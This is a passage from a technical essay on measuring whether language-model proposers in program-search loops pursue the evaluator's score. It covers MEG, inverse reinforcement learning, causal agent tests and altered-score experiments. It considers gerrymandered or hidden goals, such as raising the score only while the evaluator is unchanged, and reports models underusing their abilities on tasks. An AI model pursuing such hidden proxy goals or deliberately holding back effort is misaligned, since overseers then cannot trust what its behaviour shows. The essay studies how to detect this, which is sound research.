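| Evaluator's score | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.003 |
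| Logarithm of the logged frequency | 0.218 | 0.218 | 0.008 |
| Same edit at the same turn | 1.386 | 0.030 | 1.386 |
| Score on the seven test cases | 0.218 | 0.218 | below 0.008 |
| Logarithm of the score-blind share | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.003 |

The turn-by-turn goal fails both checks. It matches 36% of the edits in the second run, which is how often two runs with these shares would agree by chance. Reaching even 0.030 nats requires refitting β, because the original forecast gave the other 64% of edits a probability of zero.

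The other gerrymandered goals pass both checks. The frequencies recur in the second run and rarely arise in random logs because they are a real regularity in the proposer's behavior. The seven test cases pass because tuning helps more on them in every run. "Raise the score for as long as nobody changes the evaluator" would also pass, since it agrees with the real score in every run so far.

A real goal can also fail when tested on a second run. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can have very different MEG values if an early difference in their actions leads them to spend their time in different situations. In a search loop, one lucky early program can have this effect because it becomes the parent of many later ones.

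### Whether goal-directedness is objective

Every remedy still requires the observer to choose outcomes, a programming language or a class of goals. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness therefore can't be measured objectively, and that a measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples change the mouse's world. If the grid has no cheese, every route is equally good, so a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one looking for cheese. MEG is zero here because the mouse can't affect the outcome. They object that zero is also the highest value any behavior could get, so all behaviors count as equally goal-directed toward the cheese. This is a weak objection to a measure of evidence, because a mouse's behavior in a grid without cheese can't show whether it wants cheese.

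The black hole example is harder to answer. The mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it goes. If the model has a single outcome, "in the hole", MEG is zero. If it distinguishes falling in from the left and from the right, a mouse that always goes left has the maximum MEG. The same happens in program search if all edits lead to the same score through different programs. MEG is zero if the target is the score but can be very high if the target is the program, even though the proposer is the same.

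Their most serious objection is that a goal can be described at different levels of detail. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If a goal consists of a list of conditions, another condition can always be added, and there is no general way to tell whether the agent's goal is the longer list or the shorter one. If no proposal in a log adds a software library, "raise the score" and "raise the score without adding libraries" predict the log equally well.

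Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the models behind MEG assume a single agent. If two mice watch and anticipate each other, the calculation soon becomes intractable. This matters less in most search loops, because a fixed evaluator doesn't anticipate anything. Rajcic and Søgaard are just as skeptical about finding goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This result is weak evidence about language models, because researchers usually study their internal activations rather than their raw weights.

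In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument from four conditions for agency: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behavior to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice, and they call the set of these choices a reference frame.

For example, the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's replies are, may or may not count as part of the proposer. Suppose that halving it changed the probabilities of edit types in the same way as those of single tokens. The constructed proposer would then change algorithms 69% of the time and tune constants 25% of the time, and its MEG would rise from 0.210 to 0.57 nats. Observers would say that the proposer became more goal-directed if they count the temperature as part of it, and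 otherwise that the same model now operates under different conditions.

The source of an action depends on which variables the causal model contains. In an example from Abel and colleagues, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have the goal of doing so. A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A proposer with frozen weights adapts if it only has to respond differently to different prompts, but not if its response to a given prompt has to change.

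Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a proof and a precise definition of a frame to later work. They also leave open how to choose a frame. One possibility they mention is developing Dennett's intentional stance into a rule for selecting frames by how well they predict or explain behavior.

MacDermott and colleagues accept that MEG depends heavily on the chosen variables. They suggest treating it as the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and add that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. This answers much of the objection. Observers who agree on the options, outcomes, baseline and candidate goals will all get 0.210 for the constructed log, whatever they think of the proposer, just as observers who agree on a reference frame will measure the same speed.

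Unlike speed, however, MEG has no rule for converting a value from one frame to another, apart from a few inequalities. The constructed log gives 0.076 nats for the score against the score-blind baseline, 0.210 against uniform choice and 1.386 for the turn-by-turn goal, and none of these values can be calculated from the others. A value therefore means little unless the observer also reports the frame and the number of goals tried. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state the assumptions prominently and keep to suitable settings, so in practice the two sides are closer than the title of their paper suggests.

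Reporting the frame doesn't settle how narrowly to define the goal. "Raise the score" and "raise the score on these seven test cases" can share the same options, outcomes and baseline, and they fit the log about equally well. They predict different behavior from the proposer only if those seven cases are removed from the evaluator.

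## Testing an inferred goal by changing the evaluator

Removing the seven test cases would change what the proposer's edits lead to, which analyzing an existing log cannot do. A log records one proposer under one evaluator, so two explanations that predict the same edits under that evaluator fit the log equally well, however long it is. Both low and high values of MEG are therefore ambiguous.

### Explanations that fit the same log

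A low MEG may mean that the proposer is indifferent to the score, that it is deliberately trying unpromising edits to learn what they do, or that it is trying to raise the score without knowing which edits will help. β can't distinguish these explanations because it measures only how strongly the edits favor higher gains. A fifth of the constructed proposer's proposals are tidying and renaming, and any of the three explanations could account for them.

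Even if MEG is high, the proposer may be pursuing something that only correlated with the score during the run. For example, the constructed proposer might favor edits that change a program's behavior more. Changing the algorithm affects behavior most, tuning constants affects it a little, and tidying and renaming don't affect it, so this preference could produce the same shares as pursuing the score.

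MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG only measures how well a utility function predicts behavior in the situations that occurred. They suggest that true goals should keep predicting behavior when the situations change, while spurious goals should stop once they no longer correlate with the true ones, but they leave the experiments to future work. In the constructed log, an algorithm change always gains 2 points on average and tuning gains 1, so another 10,000 proposals under the same evaluator would not show what the proposer does when tuning gains more.

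### Proposers that are still exploring

MEG with the logged gains assumes that the proposer has accurate estimates of the average gain from each type of edit. Without them, there is good reason to try edits that look poor so far. Bayesian optimization, a standard search method when each evaluation takes a lot of time or resources, formalizes this reasoning. It uses a statistical model of the unknown scores, called the surrogate, and chooses the next trial with an acquisition function. This function can favor a trial because its expected score is high or because its score is uncertain. One common acquisition function adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the expected score.

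Suppose the gains of single edits vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. A proposer has seen 36 tuning edits with an average gain of 1.0, and four algorithm changes with an average gain of 0.4. The standard errors are 0.5 and 1.5, so the average gain plus one standard error is 1.5 for tuning and 1.9 for an algorithm change, and the proposer changes the algorithm. An observer who considers only the average gains would count this as a mistake, although it's a sensible way to pursue the score.

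*Inverse Bayesian Optimization* (Sandholtz, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2021) infers a person's acquisition function from their moves. In the experiment, 28 participants looked for a hidden target in a circle on a screen. Each click had to be close to the previous one, and the screen then showed a score that was higher nearer the target. The researchers changed the scale of the scores at random from round to round, so the first click revealed whether the score rose in that direction but nothing about the direction at right angles to it. On the second click, a person whose score had just risen could exploit this knowledge by going straight on or explore by turning.

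For each candidate acquisition function, the researchers calculated the best second click and fitted the function's settings to each person's actual clicks, allowing for random deviations. Different functions fitted different people. Many people explored more than any of the three standard functions could explain, so the researchers had to extend the functions to describe them.

To use this method on a search log, an observer needs the scores that were visible before each proposal, a model of what the proposer expected given those scores, and many comparable decisions. Sandholtz and colleagues had between 228 and 716 rounds per person and used only the first two moves of each round, because later moves provided little information. A search log rarely has two comparable prompts, but the observer can write some. For example, the history in a prompt could list three algorithm changes and 30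 tuning edits with the same average gain. A proposer that explores should favor algorithm changes more after this history than after one that lists 30 of each. The observer should choose the surrogate and the acquisition functions before looking at the replies, because an observer who is free to choose the proposer's beliefs afterward can explain almost any sequence of edits.

### Proposers that improve during the run

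Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that behavior has settled. Suppose that the constructed proposer's edits were spread over the run like this:

| Proposals | Tune constants | Change algorithm | Tidy code | Rename | Mean gain | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 30 | 40 | 15 | 15 | 1.1 | 0.085 |
| 101–200 | 30 | 60 | 5 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.395 |

The totals are the same as before, but MEG is more than four times as high in the second half. The proposer might have pursued the score throughout and learned from the results which edits raise it. An observer who assumed settled behavior would conclude that the proposer had become more goal-directed. The switching prior allows for changes of goal, but in this case only the proposer's knowledge would have changed.

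Jacq and colleagues introduced a method for inferring goals from learners, which assumes that each new policy is better than the last. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, rely less on steady improvement. They assume that the learner adjusts its policy in the direction that raises its expected reward fastest:

```
θ_(t+1) = θ_t + α_t × (gradient of the expected reward at θ_t, given weights ω)
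```

Here θ_t is the settings of the policy at stage t, α_t is the size of the step, and ω is the weights of the unknown reward function. The observer looks for the weights whose predicted steps are closest to the actual ones. It therefore infers the goal from how the policy changes between stages, so early mistakes are no longer a problem.

Learners can reveal more than experts. Ramponi and colleagues give the example of a driver learning a new circuit, who gets into situations an expert would avoid and shows by the next lap which of them were bad. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) finds that observing a demonstrator who is still learning can distinguish between reward functions that look identical when behavior is stationary. It also finds evidence that wrongly assuming stationary behavior harms inference, while a model that allows for learning usually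 works well even when its learning settings are wrong. In program search, a proposer that gives up renaming first and tuning later reveals which of the two it prefers, which can't be inferred from a proposer that always changes the algorithm.

The method requires several sequences of decisions from every stage of learning, because the observer must estimate each policy before comparing it with the next, but a search log usually has only one reply per prompt. To get more data, the observer could take prompts from several stages of the run and send each to the model many times, or combine many parallel runs. The gradient assumption is also doubtful for a proposer with frozen weights, which can only learn from what later prompts contain.

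### Separating effort from ability

A proposer's results depend on its ability as well as its goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and abilities for a given goal, and measure it with the ratio

```
GD = (actual average result − random result)
     / (best average result within the model's abilities − random result)
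```

A value of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, even if it did the task badly, and a value of 0 means it did no better than random choice.

The difficulty is finding the best result a model is able to achieve. In one task, a model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. The researchers first had the model estimate the height of a single block as a separate task and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times. In each simulation, they added errors from the separate task to the true heights, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest and recorded the true height of that tower. The average is what the model would achieve if it measured as carefully in the tower task as it did in the separate task.

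They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Other tasks were to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height, to build those towers despite random disturbances, and to do all of this without knowing the blocks' heights. Most models did worse than their abilities allowed, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

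Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something about the models themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" raised its results, but they were still far below what it could do, so better instructions could not close the whole gap.

The same calculation can be done for a proposer. The observer could show the model one candidate edit of each type and ask which would raise the score most. If it picked the algorithm change 80% of the time and the tuning edit 20% of the time, acting on these judgments would gain 1.8 points per proposal. The constructed proposer gains 1.3 and random choice gains 0.75, so the ratio is 0.55/1.05, or about 0.52. If acting on its judgments would gain only 1.3 points, the ratio would be 1, and lack of ability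 would explain the proposer's remaining mistakes.

This assumes that the model tries harder on the small task than on the large one. If it is equally careless on both, the ratio will still be 1. The model must also understand how the small tasks combine, and in most of the tower tasks the researchers had to nudge the models to consider more than their first idea. The ratio applies only to the stated goal, so a model trained to finish quickly may look unmotivated because it is pursuing brevity. A stone in place of the mouse can't move toward the cheese or away from it, so its actual, random and best results are all equal. The ratio is then zero divided by zero, although Rajcic and Søgaard think the correction could in theory help with such cases. The ratio is also zero divided by zero in a search where no edit can change the score.

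### Looking at what the model believes

Mistaken beliefs can make a goal-directed system look aimless, as with the proposer that predicted tidying would gain 2 points. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, published in February 2026, describes an attempt to read such beliefs from a model's internal activations. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had to walk through a grid to a visible goal square. The grids had 7 to 15 squares per side and ranged from open floors to mazes. The researchers recorded 3,000 walks.

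The share of optimal moves was 100% on open grids and 67% in mazes. This drop could reflect a weaker goal or a harder task. The researchers therefore reflected, rotated and transposed the grids and swapped the start with the goal, none of which changes the difficulty. No measure of behavior changed significantly, so the model's moves depended on where the goal was and not on accidental features of the layout.

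Another variant did reveal such an influence. When the model needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key every time. After the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of walks, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. The researchers suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. "Reach the goal" and "collect keys, then reach the goal" would explain the walks with a door equally well.

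The researchers trained a small neural network to read the model's beliefs about the contents of each square from its activations. The network identified the contents correctly about 70% of the time. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the map recovered this way. Of the moves that were not optimal on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the recovered map, and the researchers conclude that many failures came from inaccurate beliefs. Some of this agreement must be chance, because two of the four moves are often optimal on an open grid. More of the moves, about 87%, were optimal on the real grid than on the recovered map.

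Reading a belief from a model's activations doesn't show that the model acts on it. The model's moves changed only when the researchers replaced its activations in all layers at once with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. For a search loop, asking the proposer to predict the gains from its edits is easier than reading its activations, but its answers may not match the beliefs behind those edits either.

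### A causal test for goals

Models of exploration, learning and ability improve the explanation of a log, but each adds assumptions about the proposer. An experiment can avoid some of these assumptions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

In their example, a mouse stands between two squares on slippery ice. It moves the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the experimenters put the cheese on the left 90% of the time and the mouse learns of this, a mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left. It will do the same if they keep the cheese mostly on the right but make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually moves opposite to its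 choice. A mouse that goes right out of habit will keep choosing right after either change.

Kenton and colleagues criticize the compression approach of Orseau and colleagues for considering only what a system actually does. Their example is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They add that if there are few possible behaviors, a goal can't shorten the description much, because a direct description is already short. In the constructed log, for example, the totals for the score and the frequency table differ by only about 5 bits in more than 340.

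The test can also separate final goals from intermediate ones. The experimenters could give the mouse the same chance of cheese wherever it ends up. If it then stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position was only an intermediate goal, a way to get cheese. In program search, the observer could stop counting test A toward the score, tell the proposer so, and then change which edits pass test A. If the proposer still adapts its edits to pass test A, passing it is a final goal.

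Removing the gerrymandered goal's seven test cases from the score is too weak a test, because algorithm changes still gain 1 point on the other 13 cases and tuning gains 0.3, so the order of the edits stays the same. A stronger test subtracts the points from the seven cases instead of adding them. Changing the algorithm then gains nothing on average, and tuning loses 0.4 points. With β = 0.767 and uniform choice as the baseline, a proposer that pursues the total should change the algorithm in about 27% of its proposals. One that pursues only the seven cases should stay near 50%, if the prompt lists the result of every case.

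The test works only if the proposer has enough information to detect the change. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions that a system learns of before it settles on a policy from those that come afterward, when it can no longer adapt. A FunSearch prompt shows only which of two programs scored higher, so its proposer could fail the test for lack of information. Even Discovery Loop's list of 12 past ideas may be too short. With three examples of each of the four edit types and the standard deviation of 3 points assumed earlier, the difference between two average gains has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so a real difference of 1 point would be too small to detect. The observer could add the average gain of each edit type to every prompt, but would then have to repeat the original run with the same addition and fit β again.

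The proof that this method correctly identifies agents assumes that they always choose optimally and never change their policy without a reason. Language models meet neither condition. The method also gives only a yes-or-no result, whereas a goal fitted to a log lets us predict how far each share should move. Repeated runs show how much the shares move by chance.

### Runs with altered scores

The following runs change the scores in different ways. The predictions use the goal fitted to the score-blind baseline, with β = 0.518, and assume that the proposer can see the average gains.

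| Scores in the run | Tune constants | Change algorithm | Tidy code | Rename |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 37% | 47% | 11% | 6% |
| Multiplied by ten | 37% | 47% | 11% | 6% |
| Hidden | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Shuffled | about 40% | about 30% | about 20% | about 10% |
| Negated | 37% | 17% | 31% | 16% |
| First two gains swapped | 58% | 26% | 10% | 5% |

In every run with visible scores, the frequency table predicts the logged shares of 30%, 50%, 10% and 10%.

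Multiplying all scores by ten is a control, like rotating the grid. It changes the scores in the prompt but not which edits are better, so if a proposer pursues the score, its shares should stay the same. If they change, the proposer is responding to the size of the numbers, and the observer should expect similar shifts in the other runs.

If scores are hidden, the proposer should make its default kinds of edits. Shuffling assigns the scores to the wrong programs, so they carry no information about which edits help. This tests whether the mere presence of scores affects the proposer. For example, a model might change algorithms more often whenever a prompt looks like a competition, and the comparison with the score-blind baseline can't rule this out.

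When the scores are negated, tidying and renaming become the best edits because they don't lower the score. If the proposer behaves as predicted, the original score gives a gain over the baseline of about 0.076 nats in both the real and the negated run, and only the change in β from +0.518 to −0.518 shows that the proposer has reversed its preferences. The observer must therefore report the sign of β for the negated run.

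Reweighting the evaluator is a gentler change, such as counting some test cases double or rewarding speed more and accuracy less. Swapping the gains of two edit types is a practical special case because the four gains are still 2, 1, 0 and 0 points, so the observer has no reason to expect a different β. If the reweighting also shrank all the differences between gains, the observer would have to guess how much β should rise to compensate.

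Each version needs several runs from the same seed program, because proposals within a run share ancestors and so are not independent. If the share of tuning edits varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, comparing five runs with real scores to five with swapped gains would estimate the difference with a standard error of about 6 points. Five runs of 200 proposals for each of the six versions come to 6,000 proposals, which would cost $150 to $240 at the 25 to 40 proposals per dollar that Gideoni and colleagues got.

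Before the runs start, the observer should write down the candidate goals, the baseline, β, the predicted shares, and how many early proposals to ignore while the proposer learns about the change. Otherwise the observer can choose the cutoff that gives the best fit. Whoever labels the edits should not know which run each edit came from.

### The model, the proposer and the loop

The result of the test can depend on what counts as the system. A language model with frozen weights and no scores in its prompt fails on its own, because for a given prompt it produces the same distribution of programs under any evaluator. Kenton and colleagues conclude that most policies learned by reinforcement learning also fail, since a frozen policy can't adapt to new consequences. But they count the training process as an agent, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy.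 In the same way, a thermostat won't adapt if the heater starts to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. The preferences a model brings to a search may therefore be evidence of what its training aimed at, even if the frozen model fails the test.

The proposer with scores in its prompt can pass the test without any change in its weights, because different scores change the prompt. If the search also trains the model on the results, the weights can adapt too, and the observer has to test the model before and after training to see which kind of adaptation occurred.

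The whole loop will almost always pass this test. With the coin-flipping proposer, for example, the loop gains about 100 points in 200 turns by keeping only the edits that add a point. If the observer negates the evaluator, the loop keeps only the edits that remove a point, and the original score falls by about 100. The loop adapts completely even though the proposer hasn't changed, so the loop's result is no evidence about the language model in it.

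Selection can also affect the proposer's edits indirectly. After the evaluator changes, the archive fills with different programs, and a model that ignores the scores may still edit those programs differently. To measure this effect, the observer can also run a score-blind proposer under the changed evaluator. Altering only the scores in stored prompts and sampling new replies takes less compute. The parent programs stay the same, so any difference in the replies must come from the scores. This replay tests the proposer alone, whereas a full run also includes the effects of its edits on its later prompts.

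### Swapping the first two gains

The observer could swap the gains in the constructed example by doubling the reported gain of every tuning edit and halving that of every algorithm change. The average reported gain is then 2 points for tuning edits and 1 point for algorithm changes. The loop uses the altered scores both to select programs and in its prompts.

The fitted goal weights the score-blind shares by exp(0.518 × gain):

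```
tune constants:    0.4 × exp(0.518 × 2) = 1.127  →  58%
change algorithm:  0.3 × exp(0.518 × 1) = 0.504  →  26%
tidy code:         0.2                           →  10%
rename:            0.1                           →   5%
```

The frequency table still predicts 30% tuning and 50% algorithm changes. The two forecasts were hard to tell apart on the original log, but here each proposal provides an average of 0.19 nats of evidence for whichever is right. If the proposals were independent, 50 of them would give typical odds of about 12,000 to 1, so the swap is a good test of whether the proposer pursues the score. It is less useful for deciding which baseline is right, because the goal fitted against uniform choice predicts 53% and 24%, which is too close to 58% and 26% to distinguish reliably in one run of 200.

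Shares near 58% and 26% would be strong evidence that the proposer responds to what its edits gain. A preference for edits that change how programs behave would not predict this reversal. But a habit of repeating whatever worked recently would predict it, and that habit may well count as goal-directed under the definition from *Discovering Agents*. To separate the habit from planning, the observer could announce in the prompt that the evaluator will change, for example that running time will now count double, before any results reflect the change. A proposer that considers consequences can respond in its next proposal, while one that repeats past successes needs new successes first.

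Shares near 30% and 50% would favor the frequency table. The score-blind replies had a different mix, so the proposer would seem to respond to the presence of scores but not to their content. Before concluding that it doesn't pursue the score, the observer should ask it which type of edit now gains more. If it still names algorithm changes, it either missed the swap or relied on its general knowledge of programming instead of the reported numbers, and the experiment has not tested its goal. If it correctly names tuning but keeps changing algorithms, it probably isn't pursuing the reported score. It could still be pursuing the quality that the original evaluator measured, especially if the problem statement describes that quality.

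If the shares settle near 40% and 30%, the proposer has returned to its score-blind behavior. It may have treated the altered scores as implausible and ignored them. The run with shuffled scores would help interpret this result, because a proposer that discounts implausible scores should produce the same shares in that run.

The result may also lie in between. A proposer that gave equal weight to the reported gains and the gains it had come to expect would value both edits at 1.5 points, and would tune in about 48% of its proposals and change the algorithm in 36%. It might need more evidence before it gives up its expectations. A longer run would test this, because the shares should then move toward 58% for tuning and 26% for algorithm changes as results under the new evaluator accumulate.
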